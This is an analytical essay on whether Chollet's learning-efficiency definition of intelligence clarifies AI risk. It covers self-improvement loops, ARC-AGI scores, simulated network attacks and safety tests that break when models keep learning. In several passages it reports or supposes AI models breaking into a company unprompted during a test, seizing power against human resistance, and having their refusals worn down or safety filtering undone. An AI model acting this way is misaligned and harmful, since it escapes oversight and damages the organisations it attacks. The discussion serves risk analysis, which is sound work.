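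The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

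Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With that number, R would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Gains in staff productivity also overstate the gain in research as a whole, because experiments take computing power as well as labour.

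### AI systems in AI research

Other figures from 2026 show AI doing much more of the work in AI companies, but that is different from a loop that speeds itself up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Chollet and Thorstad describe this pattern, in which speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the limit.

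Anthropic's engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That doesn't make research eight times as fast, because people still have to review the code and run experiments with it. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If people remain a bottleneck because AI systems lack judgment about what to try next, this result is more relevant to self-improvement than the amount of code is.

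OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models as coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the share can't have been more than 1% at the start, and the figure measures how OpenAI uses its computing power, not how much research results from it. Chollet makes the same objection on the podcast to people who count scientific papers and patents as progress.

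According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has outlined a future in which energy or chip shortages stall these trends, but considers it unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since growth that later levels off can look exponential for a long time, as world population growth once did.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

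The loop doesn't have to improve everything AI systems do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would probably also benefit mathematics, games and software, where a computer can easily check the answer. Messier fields could lag far behind.

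Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

A narrow self-improvement loop might not add much to intelligence as Chollet defines it. Systems that improve through huge amounts of checkable practice could become excellent at optimizing code without getting much better at learning unfamiliar things from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that AI research agents might make steady progress on benchmarks but fail to find the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. However, they also raise the possibility that a narrow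 system could discover a much more efficient learning algorithm while trying to improve a benchmark score. In that case, the loop could start without efficient learning and produce it later.

### Which premise does the definition weaken?

The definition weakens step 4 of Good's argument the most, but only if a "better" machine is a more efficient learner. If learning efficiency has a limit, machines can't keep designing more efficient successors forever. Good's idea of "better" was broader, since in 1962 he wanted a machine that was larger and more economical. Machines could keep improving in those ways after reaching the limit on learning efficiency.

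The definition doesn't contradict step 1, because that step is about what a machine can do. It does weaken one kind of evidence for the step, since high scores on familiar tasks don't show that a machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity, including learning new ones. But runaway progress may not require such a machine, because one that was outstanding at AI research and mediocre at everything else could be enough.

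Replacing "ultraintelligent" with "extremely efficient at learning" would also mean that step 3 no longer follows, because the machine might not have learned to design machines. Good's 1962 version already avoids this problem by educating the machine first, and AI companies are trying hard to teach their systems AI research. So a sceptic who wants to rule out an explosion in capability has to rely on diminishing returns and bottlenecks, as Chollet did in 2017, before he proposed the definition.

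## Can a system that learns inefficiently still be dangerous?

In the spring of 2026, tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed that it was very bad at working out unfamiliar games, yet had a skill that could do serious damage. Kamradt reported that it scored 0.43% when ARC Prize tested it on the secret games of ARC-AGI-3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had it attempt a simulated attack on a company's computer network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

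The simulation has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours for it. To complete it, a model has to link many steps across several machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average.

The simulation was easy in other ways. The network was small and vulnerable, and the model started with access to it. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the defensive software that many companies use, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether such models could attack a well-defended company, and it plans tests with active monitoring and response.

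The missing penalty for failure could make a large difference. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders notice the first failure and lock the attacker out permanently, the chance stays at 30%.

The ARC score also depends partly on what a model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been a better learner than its score suggests. But tripling its score of 0.43% would give only about 1.3%, so memory settings probably don't explain most of the contrast.

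### How developers buy skill

Chollet's definition would lead us to expect this contrast. People have written an enormous amount about computers and their weaknesses, and GPT-5.5 presumably learned much of what it needed from that writing, but nobody had written about the secret games. A developer with plenty of data can produce skill in a poor learner, and there are other ways to do so.

What developers learn can replace some of the practice a system needs. After ten months of work on its Dota 2 system, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch, using the final game rules, network design and training code. Berner and colleagues report that the new version needed about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Much of the reduction came from what the developers had learned during the first run, when they changed plans many times.

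More computing power can also improve a model's performance after training. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) on each of its shorter hacking tasks. Six of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them within the limit, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. For the network simulation, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects a higher limit would raise performance further. Finding the answer quickly matters less when a model has plenty of time to try things and check the results.

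Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Suppose a model learns so inefficiently that training it costs $500 million, and the company then runs a million copies. The training cost per copy is $500, far less than it costs to train a human professional. Each copy still needs computing power to run, but the company pays for the inefficient learning only once.

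An early example is OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which played more than 42,000 games with or against people over a long weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). If a game lasts 40 minutes, one human team playing day and night would need more than three years to play that many.

Skills also spread from one company to another. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A dangerous skill that was expensive to develop may therefore become cheap to obtain within a year.

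Developers can't get every skill by spending more money, though. Chollet argued in 2019 that the neural networks of the time needed examples that densely covered the situations they would meet, which was impractical for many valuable tasks. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation alone. Driverless taxis have since gone into service in several cities, so spending did produce that skill. But it took many years, even though millions of people drive every day where cameras can record them.

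### Can many copies make up for slow learning?

Suppose an AI system needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job. The person learns it in 1,000 hours, so the system needs a million. If 100,000 copies work at the person's pace and pool their experience, they collect a million hours of it in 10 hours. The system learns the job 100 times as fast as the person, although it is a thousand times less efficient.

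The calculation assumes that every hour adds something new. A more general version is:

$$\text{speed relative to a person} = \frac{N \times u}{k}$$

N is the number of copies, k is how many times more experience the system needs than a person, and u is the share of the pooled experience that is new. In the example, N is 100,000, k is 1,000 and u is 1, which gives 100.

If the copies do similar work, u can be much lower. A hundred thousand copies that answer the same complaints about late parcels will have mostly the same experiences. If only 1% of their experience is new, the system learns no faster than a person. If only 0.1% is new, it takes ten times as long as a person.

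Pooling experience can speed up learning by much less than the increase in experience. In an experiment from the Dota 2 project, Berner and colleagues gave the system eight times as much parallel experience, with the computing power to process it, but it reached a given level only about 2.5 times as fast, or about 1.36 times as fast for each doubling. If that rate held up to 100,000 copies, together they would learn about 160 times as fast as a single copy, which is only a sixth of the person's speed.

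That is a very long extrapolation from a small experiment that covered only the early part of training. The researchers suspected that extra experience would help more later, when it became harder for the system to improve at the game. Still, one assumption changes the result of the illustration from 100 times faster to six times slower. To keep up with the person, the system would have to learn about 1.5 times as fast each time the number of copies doubled.

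Repeating data can also harm learning. When the Dota 2 system trained on each piece of data two or three times, it could take twice as long to learn. When it trained on each piece eight times, it might not learn to play competently at all. These results were early and small-scale, and other training methods may work better with repeated data.

Copies that pool their records must still learn from them. The discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* gives the example of a schoolchild who receives the raw lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Nobody would expect the child to become a great scientist. Researchers turn such notes into papers, reviews, textbooks and exercises before students learn from them, and someone or something would have to do the same for the records of 100,000 copies.

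Some kinds of experience take a long time to gather, no matter how many copies of a system are running. A wheat breeder gets one harvest a year in the open field. More copies can try more varieties in the same season if someone provides enough land, but if each year's crosses depend on the previous year's results, ten rounds of breeding still take ten years.

Other fields offer too little experience for an inefficient learner to become skilled. A diplomat might learn a great deal about arms control from the history of ten treaties. A system a thousand times less efficient would need 10,000 treaties to learn as much, far more than governments have ever signed. Running 100,000 copies would not help, because they would all read about the same few negotiations. The system might still pick up useful skills from other kinds of bargaining, but only if those skills carried over, and inefficient learners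 tend to be bad at applying what they know to a different task.

### Why brittle skill might limit the harm

An AI system that tried to take or keep power would meet resistance it hadn't trained for, and a poor learner might not adjust in time. AISI's simulation didn't include any resistance.

Recordings of ARC-AGI-3 games give some idea of what could go wrong. Kamradt describes three common failures in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often saw what an action did without working out what it was good for. They mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. They also sometimes beat a level without understanding why.

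In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did. The second level required the real rule, but the model relied on its false theory even more and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus 4.7 to produce the right idea, but less likely to settle on it and turn it into a plan.

Kamradt argues that AI agents at work will meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and procedures, and will fail in much the same ways. The argument applies equally to an agent with harmful goals. A false theory that happens to work at first could be especially damaging to such an agent, because early success would make it confident in a plan that was about to fail.

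The network simulation shows that this argument has limits. GPT-5.5 had to find its way around a network too, and it sometimes completed the simulation, probably because the network was built from familiar kinds of parts, whereas the games had their own rules. A model that has seen thousands of similar obstacles may be able to overcome one that is new only in its details.

The evidence from Dota 2 also supports both sides. OpenAI opened its system to the public partly to find out whether players could exploit it with clever strategies, as they could with its earlier one-on-one bot. Chollet called the system brittle, but only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game. The first to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

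But one team beat the public version of OpenAI's system ten times in a row by repeatedly spreading its players out and attacking in separate places. Three other teams won three in a row, according to Engadget, so four teams accounted for at least 19 of the system's 42 losses. A professional human team would probably have changed its tactics after two or three defeats. The system didn't learn from them, so anyone who discovered the weakness could keep using it.

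In a long contest, that matters more than the system's win rate of over 99%. The public had one weekend and little reason to organize, whereas governments and companies under attack would have months and could tell one another what worked. If all the attackers were copies of one model, a defence that stopped one would probably stop the rest.

Suppose such a system has 20 methods of attack and defenders find a reliable answer to one each month. If it gains no new methods, it runs out in 20 months. If it gains three every three months, it never runs out. To stay dangerous, the system needs someone or something to renew its skills as fast as defenders counter them.

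People can adapt a system to changes in its task even if it learns inefficiently. During the ten months of the Dota 2 project, the game and the network's design changed every week or two, and retraining from scratch would have taken about two months each time. Berner and colleagues instead used a method they called surgery more than twenty times to alter the network while preserving what it had learned. They roughly estimated that starting again after every major change would have stretched the project to 40 months. The resulting system kept up with the changing game, though it ended up weaker than one they later trained from scratch.

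A criminal group or a hostile government could maintain its AI systems in the same way, and its staff could handle situations too unfamiliar for the systems. So brittleness gives much less protection against people who misuse AI than against an AI system that acts on its own. A system acting alone would have to retrain itself, or get people to do it, while others tried to cut off its computing power.

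In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Nobody had directed them to do it. The break-in shows that AI attacks can work against a real company's defences, and not only in simulations like AISI's, which had no defenders. But the models may have been better learners than GPT-5.5, so the break-in doesn't show what a poor learner can do. A break-in is also a much shorter contest than a struggle with a government, and brittleness would matter more in the longer one.

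### What efficient learning would add

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger will come from better learners. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects large language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous. He still puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, because he expects a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain. One part of such a system would choose actions, and another would learn to predict how well things would turn out.

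Byrnes's views therefore show that doubts about language models need not lead to optimism. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes an old scenario in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He says he is much closer to accepting this scenario than the great majority of safety researchers are.

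If he is right, a low score for today's models could be a reason for worry as well as comfort, since a large improvement would still be to come, perhaps suddenly. But the scenario also assumes that the system needs little computing power and doesn't care whether people live or die, and neither follows from efficient learning in Chollet's sense. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against the idea that language models will remain poor learners, although its training may have included a lot of similar practice.

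Efficient learning would also weaken a safety measure that depends on withholding data from models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text about dangerous areas of biology before training. They discarded about 8–9% of the training data, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous tasks* (2025). The models did just as well on standard tests as those trained on unfiltered data.

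The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further. After up to 300 million tokens, the equivalent of roughly 2,000 books, the models still did badly on questions about biological threats. A capable student wouldn't need 2,000 books to learn a subject. The safeguard works partly because the models learn so inefficiently, and it would be much harder to keep the knowledge from a system that could learn it from a few textbooks.

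The protection may not last even today. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and removed only what it was meant to remove, but that further training could sometimes undo it. Filtering also can't stop a user from putting the missing information in a prompt, so it achieves less in models that learn better from their prompts.

Inefficient learning also makes a system easier to monitor in other ways. A company that needs trillions of words, millions of simulated attacks or years of laboratory results has to get them from somewhere, and suppliers or regulators may notice. A system that needed only a few examples would give them far less to notice, and its supply would be harder to cut off.

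### When safety tests go out of date

Most safety tests measure what a model can do during the days or weeks before its release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of events as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Because the model is frozen, a test result holds until the company releases a new version. But if the model keeps learning from its users, it soon differs from the one the testers examined.

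The article's example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests because it knows little about exploiting software weaknesses. Security researchers then use it for legitimate work, and it learns from them. Other users complain when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons. After thousands of these conversations, it refuses less often. Within months it could be better at hacking and more willing to help with it, without anyone intending either change.

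How soon a test result goes out of date depends on how fast the system gains skill. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it scores 100 on a test of hacking ability, and the model scores 60 at release. It would reach 100 in more than three years if it gained one point a month, but in four months if it gained ten.

A model with a hundred million users could learn inefficiently from each of them and still improve quickly, provided their conversations taught it different things. An efficient learner wouldn't need so many users. One customer with a private copy could teach it something dangerous in a few sessions, possibly without anyone at the company knowing.

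Some AI systems already learn after release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three kinds: systems that learn within one session, systems that store notes for later sessions, and systems whose internal settings change with use. Chatbots widely use the first two kinds of learning, while researchers are still working on the third. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the third kind had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models and was probably some way off.

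For now, the more common complaint is that models learn too little. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article for people who build AI products, says a system is often no better on its 500th day of use than on its first. When a user corrects a mistake, the correction rarely helps anyone else. Companies have a strong commercial reason to change this, and doing so would also have safety benefits, because a model that learned from a single correction would be easier to fix after something went wrong.

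The same ability would let other people undo the developer's corrections. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training currently comes last, so nothing later changes the model's goals. If a model kept learning, its goals could change as it thought about them, and the changes could spread to other copies through a shared memory. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* adds the risk that an attacker could use a long series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to wear down a model's refusals.

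Testing the model again after every change would solve the problem in principle. The *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk at a conference on systems that keep learning, warns that current tests are too expensive to run continually. Testers already struggle with models that don't change, and some told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. If each customer's copy learned separately, there could be thousands of different systems to test.

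Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes instead of relying on a single result. Before release, developers would put copies through many simulated histories, including hostile ones, to see what they could become. After release, monitoring software would try to predict how each copy would change. The proposal is sensible, but it would work best for slow learners. The less experience a system needs to learn a new skill, the more possible histories could make it dangerous, and the less warning monitoring would give.

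A model can fail in ways its testers did not foresee without learning anything new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew access. The company attributes these failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

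### Which risks need efficient learning?

Some of the harms people fear from AI require only skill, which developers can produce through extensive training. Others require a system to handle situations it could not have practised for. The table sorts some examples, assuming that the systems have goals or users that would lead them to cause the harm.

| Risk | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Break-ins at many poorly defended organizations | Skill and copies |
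| Helping someone carry out a known kind of attack | Skill, because the person can deal with surprises |
| A long campaign run by a government or criminal group | Skill, if people retrain the system and handle what is new |
| Gaining a dangerous skill after safety tests | Efficient learning, or inefficient learning from very many users |
| Recovering knowledge that developers removed | Efficient learning, or a large supply of the missing data |
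| Inventing a weapon in a field where experiments are slow and few | Efficient learning, unless knowledge from other fields is enough |
| Holding power alone against human resistance for years | Probably efficient learning, unless speed and numbers make up for it |

The risks near the top of the table could still be very serious. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts against weak networks would get into about 300 of 1,000 organizations with such networks, without needing to learn from the 700 failures. Better defences would lower that number whether or not AI systems ever became efficient learners.

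The last risk in the table is the hardest to classify, because a system might try to win before anyone could respond. It would then have less need to adapt during the struggle, but its plan would have to work the first time, in a situation that had never occurred before. An inefficient learner could prepare only by rehearsing the plan many times in simulation, and the simulation would have to predict how people would react.

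## Can the definition make AI risk claims testable?

Chollet's definition could make some claims about AI risk testable, but learning efficiency can't yet be used to predict harm the way carbon dioxide levels are used to predict warming. In the comparisons available so far, ARC scores are only loosely related to what AI systems achieve elsewhere. There is also no accepted way to estimate expected harm from a level of learning efficiency.

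### What a warning about a physical hazard contains

Adams's complaint that "intelligence" is not a technical term leads to a fair objection. A warning about a physical hazard is based on a quantity that anyone can measure and a law that links that quantity to harm. The sceptic argues that warnings about superintelligence have neither.

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how carbon dioxide in the air affects the temperature at the ground. He found that each doubling of the gas would add roughly the same amount of warming, about 5 to 6 °C. In modern notation:

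$$\Delta T = S \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one, and S is the warming from one doubling. The concentration has risen by about half since before the industrial era, so with Arrhenius's S of about 5.5 °C the planet should eventually warm by about 3.2 °C. It has warmed by about 1.4 °C so far. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the oceans warm slowly and other pollutants also affect the temperature. But climate scientists now put S at about 3 °C, and they could correct Arrhenius's estimate because he had given a specific number.

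Even this law doesn't describe the harm that warming causes. Arrhenius wanted to explain ice ages, and he later suggested that people would enjoy a warmer climate. Other researchers had to work out what extra heat does to harvests and coastlines, and their estimates are much less exact than the link between carbon dioxide and temperature. So it would be unfair to demand a precise formula for harm from people who worry about AI, but it is reasonable to ask them for a quantity that different people can measure with the same result, and for evidence that it predicts something that matters.

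### Does ARC meet Chollet's own standards?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so researchers have to use ARC to measure skill-acquisition efficiency. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a good intelligence test should state its scope and be reliable, meaning that researchers who independently test the same system reach the same conclusions. It should also be valid, meaning that success on the test predicts success at real-world tasks within that scope, and the test's makers should establish this statistically.

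**Reliability.** The choice of harness can change which company's model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* leaderboard, with scores up to November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Faisal's figures for the Standard harness put Fable 5.2 more than ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The leaderboard doesn't show which harness was used for each score, though Argon's score matches its result with the Provider Adapter.

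More reasoning doesn't always improve the score. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no extended reasoning but only 17.5% with a small amount. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Chollet gave the model's best score on that harness as 66% in a post, instead of 62.7%.

Each harness poses a somewhat different problem, so these differences don't prove that ARC-AGI-3 is unreliable under fixed conditions. The foundation could test its reliability by running one model several times with the same harness and settings, but each run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

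The foundation describes the games as tightly bounded, but it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. Using a score on the games as evidence about AGI, or about danger, assumes that performance on the games is connected to that broader ability.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC's validity was "not established". He proposed starting with large studies of people. Once AI systems could solve the puzzles, researchers would test whether the best solvers were also useful in the real world. He expected a human-level solver to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His evidence was that people who do well on similar tests tend to do well at other mental tasks.

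In people, different mental abilities tend to go together, but this need not hold for machines, because a developer can train a system to be good at one thing only. Chollet saw this risk and called his claims highly speculative. He compared them to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to many other abilities.

AI systems have now solved ARC-AGI-1, so researchers can check. That test can no longer separate the leading models, because ten leaderboard entries are tied at 98.5%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are more informative, especially the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with those from *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

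| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% (Standard) or 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, September 2026 | 61 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was at least eight times as high as Sol's, but its scores on the three broader indexes were about the same or slightly higher. If ARC-AGI-3 strongly predicted general usefulness, we would expect a larger difference on those indexes.

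But a single pair of models is weak evidence, and the broad indexes may mostly measure knowledge and practised skill, which ARC is designed to exclude. The 4-point gain on Epoch's index also matters, because at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, it corresponds to about 1.8 times as much effective computing power. Astra also needed only a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks.

Scores on the ARC tests don't agree as closely as they should if the tests measured a single ability. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but still beat GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, with 10.05%. Different harnesses may explain part of this, since ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 two months before it began reporting results for both harnesses.

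Game scores and performance on real-world tasks can differ in both directions. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the games with OpenAI's statement that the model had carried out the final stage of a smaller model's training by itself. If OpenAI is right, a system can do work that matters for AI self-improvement while failing at most of the games.

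The opposite mismatch appeared in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found them mostly negative. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often can't tell what its user wants. Yet the same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which is supposed to test whether a player can infer an unstated goal. People who post their reactions may not be typical, but the complaint suggests that inferring a game designer's goal and inferring a user's goal are different skills.

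Professional work seems to be much harder than the games. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test covering eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and law, on which the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be hard for the best models, which partly explains the low score. The result shows that a model can master the games without mastering those fields, but not whether models with higher ARC scores do better at the work. A result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, could have helped with that comparison, but OpenAI reported none, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

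### From a score to an amount of harm

Even if ARC reliably measured learning efficiency and predicted how fast a system would pick up real skills, there would still be no accepted function relating efficiency to harm.

The effect of a given learning efficiency depends on what the system has the chance to learn, who runs it, how many copies there are, what they can reach and how well people defend themselves. A change in any of these could outweigh a large change in efficiency. Carbon dioxide is different, because a tonne of it has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

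It is uncertain whether higher skill-acquisition efficiency would increase or reduce AI risk overall. It might increase the danger from criminals, who could teach a system harmful skills more easily, but reduce the danger from accidents, because the system would be easier to correct.

The model from Cunningham and colleagues is closer to a law of this kind. It gives a threshold above which AI research would keep accelerating by itself. But it predicts acceleration rather than harm, and it measures capability with Epoch's index, which doesn't correct for how much training a system received.

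### How have forecasts based on ARC turned out?

People can also come to trust a measure if forecasts based on it come true. Several forecasts based on ARC have failed, mostly because AI systems improved faster than expected.

The failed prediction that bears most directly on the definition was ARC Prize's own. Its test was built to measure how many moves AI systems need compared with people, and the foundation predicted that they would continue to need more. Less than six months after the launch, that held only for brute-force methods. The foundation deserves credit for publishing the failed hypothesis alongside the result.

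Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, made a bolder forecast in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Speaking for himself, he said that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would master the games, and that a big AI company wouldn't manage it by spending money and computing power. OpenAI's commercial model Astra then scored 99.9%. People outside OpenAI can't see everything it changed in Astra, so a new idea may have been behind the result, but the result still came from a big AI company and not from the unknown outsider Donkers thought might appear.

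Chollet's record is more mixed. In June 2024, according to the forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, he said that only experiments could settle whether language models would master ARC-AGI-1, but he doubted that making them larger would be enough. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called the result surprising and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

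His narrower claim still held, because o3 was a reasoning model and not merely a larger one. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. But anyone who had concluded from his doubts that the benchmark would remain unbeaten for years was proved wrong within months.

Other people used low ARC scores to argue that AGI was far away. In a discussion of the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one writer treated the 3% as evidence against AGI in the very near term and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as a better guide to progress than any other measure. By November 2026, the top score on that leaderboard was 95.8%. Another post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, cites both grid tests as low bars that reveal the weaknesses of the best models. Its forecast may still come true, but those tests no longer support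 it.

Alberto did better with a simple extrapolation. He wrote in July that AI systems would master ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if the line on the chart continued, and Astra did so in September. One success from a handful of points doesn't make extrapolation reliable, but it does suggest that a theory about what language models lack is a poor basis for deciding how long people have to prepare.

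### Unsolved means no AGI, but solved doesn't mean AGI

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Donkers told Push to Talk that mastering it wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident AGI hadn't arrived while the test remained unsolved. This reasoning is sound. If an AGI can do whatever people can, and people can solve the games, then a system that can't solve them isn't an AGI. A system that can solve them might still lack other abilities that people have.

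Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told the same newsletter that the foundation makes a falsifiable claim: people can do these problems and AI can't, so AGI isn't here. Astra's result falsified the claim that AI can't do these problems. The broader claim that AGI isn't here is much harder to refute, because the foundation can build another test whenever AI systems master the current one. Soon after the launch, a poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would respond to high scores by saying that companies had gamed the test and by releasing ARC-AGI-4. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, but it didn't dismiss Astra's result as a trick.

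Chollet had said he would do this. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor reported his view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. But the same report presented the test as a way to warn people when AGI arrived, which a test that can only rule AGI out can't do.

The foundation could make its broader claim easier to refute by saying in advance when it would stop looking for new tests. ARC-AGI-3 took eleven game developers, so the foundation might, for example, promise to accept that the gap had closed if a team of that size spent a year looking for tasks that most people can learn and the best AI systems can't, and found none.

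A solved test is still evidence of AGI, though not proof. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is an AGI, and is certain that an AGI would pass. If a model that isn't an AGI would have only a 5% chance of passing, a pass raises the 10% to about 69%. If it would have an 80% chance, a pass raises the 10% only to about 12%. Someone who shared Donkers's view in the spring should have put a non-AGI's chance of passing near 5%. It would be inconsistent to raise that estimate to 80% only after seeing Astra's score.

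People can also agree on the score but disagree on the definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first of four stages of AGI. A system at that stage works effectively within one domain under close supervision, handles connected tasks over several days, spots gaps in its own knowledge and improves its actions through memory and self-criticism. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that there isn't yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI. A safety team couldn't use either verdict to determine whether the model can break into a hospital's computers.

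### Do rival measures do better?

Three other measures are candidates for the quantity that risk claims need. None of them measures skill-acquisition efficiency directly.

| Measure | What it counts | A recent value | A known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Moves needed in unfamiliar games | 100% (GPT-6.2) | The top score leaves no room to measure further progress |
| METR's time horizon | Length of the tasks a model completes half the time | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | Unreliable above 16 hours |
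| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined results on many tests | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | Hides differences between fields |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Cognitive abilities compared with those of a well-educated adult | 57% (GPT-5) | A high total can hide a crippling weakness |

METR's time horizon is the easiest measure to interpret. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, so they resemble real work more than coloured-grid puzzles do, though many jobs are messier and harder to score.

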